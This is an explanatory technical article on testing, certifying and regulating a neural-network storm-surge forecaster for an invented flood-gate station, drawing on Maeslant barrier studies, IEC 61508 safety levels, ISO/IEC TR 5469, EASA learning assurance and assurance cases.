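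Bakker and colleagues found an error of this kind in their own storm model. The model produced 0.29 closures a year, almost three times the official figure of about 0.10, perhaps because the simulated surges stayed near their peak for too long. They multiplied all frequencies by 0.34 to compensate, which corrects the number of closures but not the shape of the simulated storms.

### Storms in quick succession at the Maeslant barrier

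A gate that has just closed may still be damaged when the next storm arrives, because repairs can take weeks or even a year. A long storm can also require several closures, because the barrier has to open between high tides if the river water behind it rises above the sea. Bakker and colleagues estimated how much both problems add to flood risk.

The record from Hoek van Holland for 1953 to 2018 contains 143 storm peaks above 2.12 m. Of the 142 intervals between successive peaks, 13 were two days or shorter, five times as many as the concentration of storms in winter would explain. But only about 4.5% of the peaks were high enough to require a closure.

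The researchers assumed that an ordinary closure fails 1% of the time, the legal maximum, and that a closure within a month of an earlier storm's closure fails 5% of the time. They assumed a 0.5% failure rate for a second closure in the same storm, because the barrier's walls are usually still in the channel and only have to sink again.

| | Current sea level | 50 cm higher |
|---|---|---|
| Closures per year | 0.10 | 0.89 |
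| Share of closures within a month of another | 2.3% | 18.4% |
| Yearly chance of a failed closure, ignoring succession | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 112 |
| Yearly chance, including it | 1 in 900 | 1 in 62 |

Most of the last column can be checked by hand. With the higher sea level, the average failure probability per closure is

0.816 × 1% + 0.184 × 5% = 1.74%

At 0.89 closures a year, that is about 1 failure in 65 years. Second closures in the same storm account for the small remaining difference. Storms in quick succession therefore add little to the risk today, but would nearly double it after a rise of 50 cm.

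These results depend heavily on the assumed failure probabilities, which Bakker and colleagues call a rough first estimate without supporting data. The study's preprint, *Storm Surge Clusters, Multi-Peaked Storms* (2024), assumed that a second closure in the same storm fails 11% of the time instead of 0.5%. That assumption is the main reason it put the current risk at 1 in 540.

How often two closures would occur within a month of each other is also uncertain. If closures were independent and equally likely all year, this would happen about once in 1,200 years. Bakker and colleagues estimate once in 435 years. Van den Brink and de Goederen's synthetic weather gives once in 150 years, with an uncertainty of more than a factor of two. Measurements can't show which estimate is right, because the two closest exceedances of 3.00 m at Hoek van Holland since 1888 were 1.2 years apart.

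The station's simulations should therefore include second peaks that arrive while the gate is still closed, half open or waiting for a repair. Engineers could require at most 80 late commands in 1,000 simulated floods, and at most 4 in 100 floods that follow another peak within two days. Either result would be evidence of a miss rate below 10% in the simulated climate. The system should meet both limits with the original wind stress and with the stronger version.

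### Injecting faults

Engineers usually simulate storms with all the equipment working. In fault injection, they break something during the simulated storm and watch how the system responds. They might freeze the gauge reading, delay the weather forecast, send centimetres instead of metres, crash the network's software or stop a motor.

Deliberately introducing a fault in a test can show whether the monitor notices it and whether the fallback controller takes over in time. The test doesn't measure how often the fault will occur in service, and it covers only faults that someone has thought of. To find the flaw in the aircraft filter on Qantas Flight 72, for example, its designers would have had to try repeated spikes 1.2 seconds apart.

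The timing of a fault also matters. With 20 kinds of fault and 36 forecast cycles in six hours, there are 720 ways to inject a single fault. Two different faults, each injected in any cycle, make 246,240 combinations. Testing them all at one second each would take just under three days, which is feasible for a small simulated station but not on real equipment.

The natural time limit at the station is the one hour left when the water is at 1.50 m and rising at its fastest. The station passes if the gate starts closing within that hour after any single fault is injected at that moment. Passing with a jammed motor requires a second drive. For pairs of faults, engineers could accept an immediate alarm instead, if a crew can close the gate by hand in time.

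### Testing the real computer

The next stage, hardware in the loop, uses the actual control computer. A simulator sends it the electrical signals that the gauges would send and reads the commands intended for the motors. This can expose problems that a desktop simulation misses, such as wrong unit conversions, late forecasts, or a computer that loses its record of the gate's movement when it restarts.

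The test runs in real time, so a two-day storm takes two days, and the station could replay 50 such storms in 100 days. Engineers therefore have to choose which storms to replay, starting with those that came closest to causing failure in simulation. The station would pass if every command matched the one from the desktop simulation, every forecast finished within one minute, and the computer resumed an interrupted closure within 10 minutes of a restart.

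The sea and the gate are still simulated, so rust, debris and worn seals don't appear. A trial closure in calm weather covers some of these, but it doesn't show how the gate behaves in storm waves. The Maeslant barrier has a trial closure every year before the storm season.

### Silent operation beside the existing system

In silent operation, the new system receives live readings and records what it would do, while the existing system controls the gate. Engineers can then find problems that don't appear in tidy archives, such as a weather forecast that arrives late on busy days or a file whose format changes without notice.

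A year of silent operation is good evidence about common software faults. If all 52,600 forecasts arrive without a crash, the crash rate is probably below 1 in 17,500, as long as crashes are independent. But the year provides little evidence about performance in floods, because it contains only about one. The new system's closures also remain untested. If it would have closed the gate an hour before the existing system did, the later readings still show the effects of the actual closure.

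At the station, silent operation could last two winters. To pass, the new system would have to produce at least 99.9% of its forecasts on time and miss no closure that proved necessary. Engineers would also have to explain every case in which the new and existing systems disagreed about whether to close the gate. The test requires a gauge on the sea side of the gate.

### Limited authority

After silent operation, the system can begin to act within limits, perhaps first by advising people. The model that Trace-Kleeberg and colleagues evaluated has guided maintenance decisions at the Maeslant barrier since late 2021, with probability limits chosen by expert judgement. The detailed evaluation came only afterwards. Using a model before evaluating it in detail may be acceptable when it advises maintenance staff, but it would be reckless when the model moves a gate.

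The station's guard lets engineers increase the network's authority gradually. At first they keep the guard's threshold at 2.00 m and record whether the network alone would have closed the gate in time. They can then count the network's misses without flooding the town.

They could then raise the guard's threshold by 0.10 m each winter. With the guard at 2.10 m, a wrong forecast and the fastest rise would bring the water to 3.10 m, 0.10 m above the flood level. A winter counts as a pass if the network makes no late decision and every closure finishes within two hours. After any late decision, the threshold returns to 2.00 m until engineers find the cause.

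This stage can show how the station responds to its own closures and how people respond to the station, but it can't provide the missing statistics. Raising the threshold to 2.50 m would take five winters, with about five floods in total, and five successes would support only the claim that the miss rate is below 45%. So most of the evidence for the network's forecasts in floods still has to come from simulation.

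### Changes that reopen the evidence

These results apply only to the version and environment tested. Retraining the network changes its weights, so engineers have to repeat the replay, the simulations and the fault injection, then run the new version alongside the old one without acting on its output. They also need new test storms, because repeated attempts make a lucky pass more likely. A network that misses one flood in five has an 11% chance of passing a test on ten floods by luck. If engineers retrained it ten times and each version had the same independent chance, the chance of at least one passing would be 68%. Engineers should therefore hold some storms back for the final test.

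A new gauge can have a different delay and respond differently to waves, so engineers can run it beside the old one for a winter. If the readings agree within, say, 0.02 m in calm and rough water, the replay results probably remain valid. Engineers still have to repeat the fault injection and hardware tests, because the new gauge can fail in new ways.

Improving a weather model can make a surge forecast worse if the forecast uses a neural network trained on the old model's errors. Suppose the old model's winds were always 10% too strong, which made their force on the water 21% too large. The network would have learned to reduce the wind's effect to compensate. If a new model gets the wind right, the network will still make that reduction and forecast a surge of 1.00 m as about 0.83 m. Engineers can test for this if the weather centre runs its new model on past storms, as ECMWF has done for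 its seasonal forecasts. Otherwise they may have to wait for an archive of the new model's forecasts to build up. New versions have already replaced both models behind the forecasts that Trace-Kleeberg and colleagues used, and these versions did not yet have sixteen years of past forecasts to replay.

Climate change alters the test conditions even if the system stays the same. Van den Brink and de Goederen estimate that the frequency of Maeslant barrier closures doubles with every 18 cm of sea-level rise, and that the frequency of paired closures within a short time doubles with every 10 cm. Engineers can add a higher sea level to old storms, but the storms themselves may change too. KNMI's synthetic weather describes the present climate, as van den Brink (2020) explains in *Het gebruik van de ECMWF seizoensverwachtingen*, a technical report on the set. De Valk and van den Brink mention that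 former tropical cyclones could become important in future. Engineers could repeat the station's simulations every five years with updated sea levels and storms, and sooner if the water rises faster than the 0.5 m per hour on which the guard depends.

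## What standards and laws require before deployment

Test results and proofs can settle whether the station may go live only after someone has decided how reliable it must be. For electronic safety systems, engineers usually follow IEC 61508. This standard covers functional safety, the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. It does not cover measures such as a higher sea wall, which also protects a town but has no inputs to respond to.

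### From a hazard to a failure limit

A basic guide by the standard's publisher, IEC (2004), describes a rotating blade under a hinged cover. The hazard analysis shows that the blade could injure a cleaner and must stop within one second once someone lifts the cover by 5 mm. Stopping the blade is the safety function. A risk assessment then determines how reliably the function must work, based on how severe an injury could be and how often people lift the cover.

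The standard has four grades of reliability, known as safety integrity levels (SILs). Brown (2000), in *Determination of Safety Requirements for Safety-Related Protection and Control Systems*, lists the limits for functions that act only when needed:

| Level | Failure probability on demand |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | from 1 in 100 to just under 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | from 1 in 1,000 to just under 1 in 100 |
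| SIL 3 | from 1 in 10,000 to just under 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | from 1 in 100,000 to just under 1 in 10,000 |

Brown also gives the calculation that leads to a level:

allowed failure probability = tolerable accidents per year / accidents per year without the safety function

The invented station faces one dangerous tide a year. Its earlier limit of 1 in 10 is just too lenient for SIL 1, and IEC 61508 does not apply below SIL 1. If a flood could kill people and the town tolerated only one every 500 years (also an invented figure), the limit would be 0.002 floods a year divided by one dangerous tide a year, or 1 in 500, which is SIL 2.

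Following the guide's example, the station's requirement might read: "When the sea reaches 2.00 m, the gate shall start closing and be shut within 2 hours. The safety integrity level of this function shall be SIL 2." Keeping the river from flooding the town is a separate safety function with its own level. If one computer performs both functions without enough separation between them, the higher level applies to everything on it.

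The limit covers the whole chain from the gauge to the motors. If the gauge fails on 0.05% of demands, the code on 0.01% and the gate's machinery on 0.1%, the total is 0.16%, or 1 in 625. The station would meet its limit, with the machinery accounting for most of the failures.

The Maeslant barrier's software had much stricter limits. The limit for failing to close corresponds to SIL 4, and the limit for failing to open was stricter than the SIL 4 range.

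### Why the software rules fit a network badly

Motors and gauges wear out or break at random, so engineers can estimate their failure probabilities from records. Software fails because someone specified or wrote it wrongly, so the fault is there from the start. IEC 61508 therefore also prescribes working methods, which become stricter at higher safety integrity levels. Silmetric's *Practical SIS design and SIL verification* (2014) lists three things that must be good enough for a system to reach a level: its structure, its precautions against design faults and its failure probability.

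The software methods depend heavily on traceability. An engineer can take the rule that closes the gate at a forecast of 2.59 m and point to the requirement behind it, the line of code that implements it and the test that checks it. The engineer can also check which requirement any line of code serves, and delete the line if it serves none.

No single line of code in a neural network implements a requirement such as "never forecast a south-easterly storm more than 0.40 m too low", because all the weights contribute to every forecast.

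ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety functions, assesses which of the software methods in IEC 61508 still work for AI. The Bureau of Indian Standards published the same text as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). Many methods still work, including version control, interface tests, simulation and repeated tests after a change. Engineers can also review the program that performs the network's multiplications as they would any other code. But coding standards and strict programming languages are very difficult to apply to the trained model, and a formal proof is hardly possible for a whole AI application.

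Sometimes even the requirement is hard to write. TR 5469 gives the example of detecting every pedestrian on a road, which would require designers to define every form a pedestrian can take, including a person in a wheelchair. The requirement is easier to write for the gate, because a gauge can later show how far a forecast was off. But engineers can only compare forecasts with peaks that have occurred or that they have simulated.

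### Classifying the network by its role

TR 5469 assigns each use of AI a usage level based on its role in the safety function. The examples in the table apply TR 5469's definitions to the invented station.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example at the station |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | part of the safety system, can make its decisions automatically | forecaster that alone determines when the gate closes |
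| A2 | part of the safety system, makes no automatic decisions | network that warns of drift in the guard's gauge |
| B1 | used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | tool that generates the guard's code |
| B2 | used only in development, for a function that cannot decide automatically | tool that helps design a warning display |
| C | outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | forecaster that can close the gate before the guard has to |
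| D | no effect on the safety function, because of sufficient separation | forecast for the town's website, on a separate computer |

It also sorts the technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for Class I. For Class II they cover only part of the development, but engineers can fill the gap with other methods, such as more verification. For Class III no known combination of methods is sufficient. A formula with three coefficients that an engineer can check might be Class I. A small forecasting network with proven limits could be Class II, while a weather-scale model would be hard to move out of Class III.

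The example classification allows an AI component at levels A1 to C to learn only before it goes into service, while one at level D may also learn during operation. A forecaster that retrained itself after every storm would not be allowed, even with a guard in place, because it could still affect how often the guard has to act and so would not qualify for level D.

TR 5469 gives guidance but no binding requirements. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, has three parts, covering requirements, guidance and examples. Engineers are meant to use the requirements together with existing functional safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry by the German standards body DIN. The examples were still a committee draft when their comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* by the Serbian standards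 institute ISS.

IEC 61508 is also under revision, but the 2010 edition remains current. The final draft of the new Part 2, which covers the complete electronic system, entered the approval stage on 29 May 2026, according to the Albanian listing in DPS's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*. According to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development*, the third edition should appear in early 2027. A station built now would have to follow the 2010 edition, with TR 5469 as a guide to the gaps.

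### Learning assurance in aviation

Aviation regulators have worked out the most detailed alternative to tracing code. The usual standard for flight software, DO-178C, applies only to conventional programs, as He and Schumann point out. For neural networks, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed an approach called learning assurance. It traces requirements to the data, the training and the tests instead of to lines of code. In outline, the steps are:

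1. State what the network must do and in which conditions it will operate.
2. Collect the data, check that they cover those conditions, and keep the training and test data apart.
3. Choose the network's structure, the training method and the measures of success, and record the choices.
4. Train the network and verify it on data it has not seen.
5. Convert it for the computer that will run it, and check that the conversion has not changed its behaviour unacceptably.
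6. Verify the converted network against the requirements, then test it as part of the whole system.

For the flood gate, the first step would include the wind directions, surge heights and river levels that the forecaster has to handle. If the engineers find no storms from the south-east in the data at the second step, they must obtain data on such storms, perhaps by simulation, or exclude that direction and have a fixed rule handle it. They can't rely on the accuracy tests to reveal the gap, because the test data may lack those storms too.

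In He and Schumann's example of a taxiing aircraft, the training data came from drives down the runway from different starting positions. The data covered normal operation well but included no aircraft entering halfway along the runway, so the designers had to decide whether to add such cases.

EASA's 2021 guidance also includes objectives for the safety of the whole system and for the risks that remain. The taxiing tests show why these are necessary in addition to average accuracy scores. When He and Schumann simulated a patch of dirt on the camera lens, the network that performed better overall failed for some positions of the patch, while the other was less sensitive to it.

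Learning assurance opens the development process to inspection, but even fully documented data may contain too few storms to show that the failure rate is low.

The standards bodies EUROCAE, in Europe, and SAE International, in the US, have been developing a joint process standard for machine learning in aircraft, designated ED-324 by EUROCAE and ARP6983 by SAE. It is intended to give manufacturers and regulators a common way to show compliance, which guidance from a single agency cannot do.

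### Runtime assurance and US military rules

Another way to certify a system is to rely on a safeguard and require less proof about the network. *Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) examines whether this could satisfy MIL-HDBK-516C, the US military's airworthiness criteria, for a neural network that controls a vehicle through a safety filter.

The criteria assume a direct argument that the aircraft is safe if the controller and the vehicle each have the required properties. When the controller uses a neural network, it is impractical to verify the controller's properties completely. Rowanhill and colleagues replaced the direct argument with an indirect one. They argue that the vehicle stays within the safety constraints because every command passes through the filter, which lets through only commands that satisfy them.

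They analysed two sections of the handbook and found two criteria that needed this indirect argument. One requires a plan for verifying all the system's functions, and they consider the argument fully applicable to it. The other requires an evaluation of whether the software contributes to hazards, and here the argument helps only with hazards that the filter's constraints prevent.

The argument requires 51 pieces of evidence, including mathematical proofs, simulation results and expert reviews. Much of it concerns how the vehicle moves, how strong disturbances can be, and whether the filter always has a safe command available.

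The study is a good template for an argument, but it doesn't show that such a system would be approved. Rowanhill and colleagues did not have time to analyse other important sections, including those on control behaviour, and they report no certification of an actual aircraft.

### Safety components under the EU AI Act

As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act defines a safety component as a part that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. An AI system counts as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

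That list does not mention flood defence. A network that protects a drinking-water supply from salt water could plausibly fall under "supply of water", but the case is weaker for a gate that only protects a town from flooding. The gate's operator would need a legal opinion, because danger to people does not by itself put a use on the list. Safety components can also be high-risk if they belong to products, such as lifts, that already require an outside assessment under EU law.

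The 2026 Omnibus amended the act, postponing the duties for listed uses to 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The duties include managing risks, checking the quality of the training data, keeping logs, enabling human oversight, and achieving adequate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The evidence they require overlaps with what a safety engineer would collect anyway, but they set no failure probability comparable to a SIL, so meeting them would not show that the gate closes in 499 of 500 floods.

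### Guidance from cybersecurity agencies

In December 2025, the US cyber agency CISA and partner agencies from several countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment. The four voluntary principles are to understand the risks of AI, use it only where there is a good case for it, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and ways to fail safely.

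For the station, this adds attackers to the hazard analysis. The forecaster needs a connection to a weather centre, and an attacker could use that connection to send false wind data or reach the control computer. The guard needs no such connection, so designers can build it without one.

### The station with and without a guard

The independent guard changes what has to be proved about the network. With the guard in place, the guard performs the safety function, which is to start closing the gate at a measured level of 2.00 m, and the network is at usage level C. Without it, the forecaster and the closing rule perform the safety function, and the network is at level A1.

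In both versions, the town tolerates being flooded once in 500 years, and the gauge, the conventional code and the machinery together fail on 0.16% of demands. Without the guard, the forecaster can therefore miss at most 0.20 − 0.16 = 0.04% of floods, or 1 in 2,500. To show this with 95% confidence, engineers would need about 7,500 test floods without a miss. At one flood a year, only simulation could supply that many.

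The closing threshold would have to change too. Suppose a flood peaks just above 3.00 m and forecast errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.20 m. To miss no more than 1 in 2,500 such floods, the gate must close at a forecast of about 3.00 − 3.35 × 0.20 = 2.33 m instead of 2.59 m. If the standard deviation in storms is 0.40 m, the threshold falls to 1.66 m. The gate would then probably close more often than with a guard at 2.00 m, which would defeat the purpose of using the forecast.

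With the guard, the designers don't have to claim a failure rate for forecasts that are too low, but they still have to show that the network can't block the guard or keep the gate shut while the river rises.

| | With the guard | Without the guard |
|---|---|---|
| What must detect a dangerous tide | measured level and a fixed rule | the neural network's forecast |
| Usage level | C | A1 |
| Allowed rate of missed floods for the network | no limit needed | 1 in 2,500 |
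| Most demanding evidence | fastest rise, closing time and separation | thousands of realistic test floods |
| Closures per year in the earlier example | at least 40 | 8, before lowering the threshold |

The version that is easier to justify is therefore also the one that benefits least from the forecast.

Designers may want to count the network as partial protection so that they can build a cheaper guard. If the network missed only one flood in ten years, the guard would be needed 0.1 times a year and could fail on at most 1 in 50 of those occasions (0.002/0.1). It would then have to meet SIL 1 instead of SIL 2. IEC 61508 permits some credit of this kind. According to Brown, designers may claim a dangerous failure rate as low as one per 100,000 hours, or about one in 11 years, for a control system that does not follow the standard.

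But TR 5469 reserves level C for AI whose failure is not critical to keeping the risk acceptable. If the guard is allowed to be weaker because of the network, the network's failure becomes critical, and level C is hard to defend. The calculation also assumes that the guard and the network fail independently, although they use the same gate. If the gate's machinery jams on 1 in 1,000 demands, the town floods about once in 1,000 years, however good both controllers are.

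Requiring an operator to confirm each closure would not solve the problem either. The British regulator HSE typically assumes that a person fails to take the correct action on 1 demand in 10, or at best 1 in 100. Both rates are far above the station's limit of 1 in 500, and higher than the 1 in 1,000 that the designers of the Maeslant barrier assumed.

### Laying out an assurance case

An assurance case connects the evidence about a system to the decision to deploy it. It starts with a main claim about the system, breaks it into smaller claims, explains why these are enough to support the main claim, and attaches evidence to each. Rowanhill and colleagues draw theirs as a tree, so a reviewer can see which evidence supports which claim.

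For the station with the guard, the main claim is that the sea floods the town no more than once in 500 years on average. The argument is that the guard shuts the gate in time on at least 499 of 500 dangerous tides, whatever the network does. This requires four smaller claims:

| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The guard acts before the true level passes 2.00 m. | It has its own gauge, and its threshold allows for delays and measurement errors. | gauge comparisons, verified code, injected faults |
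| The gate then shuts before the water reaches 3.00 m. | The water rises by at most 0.5 m per hour, and closing takes at most 2 hours. | tide records, storm simulations, timed closures |
| The network cannot stop the guard. | The guard has a separate computer and power supply, and its command has priority. | inspection of the wiring, tests with a crashed or corrupted network |
| The equipment fails on no more than 1 in 500 demands. | The failure probabilities of its parts add up to 1 in 625. | maintenance records, regular tests of the gauge and gate |

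A second case must cover flooding from the river, with its own guard and evidence. Otherwise the station could satisfy every claim in the table by keeping the gate permanently shut.

Without the sea guard, the first and third claims are replaced by a claim that the forecaster recognises all but 1 in 2,500 floods at least two hours before the water reaches 3.00 m. The evidence would include the learning-assurance records, calibration in storms and the 7,500 simulated floods. Using simulated floods requires a further claim that the simulator's storms resemble real ones closely enough. TR 5469 recommends checking whether a simulator suits the purpose, can reveal the relevant faults, contains errors and reproduces real measurements. The last check is the hardest for the gate because engineers have few real floods to compare with the simulated ones.

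Reviewers should look for the single observation that would undermine each claim. One storm in which the water rises at 0.6 m per hour might undermine the guard's second claim. Before the case could support automatic operation again, the engineers would have to lower the threshold to 3.00 − 2 × 0.6 = 1.80 m or find a faster gate.
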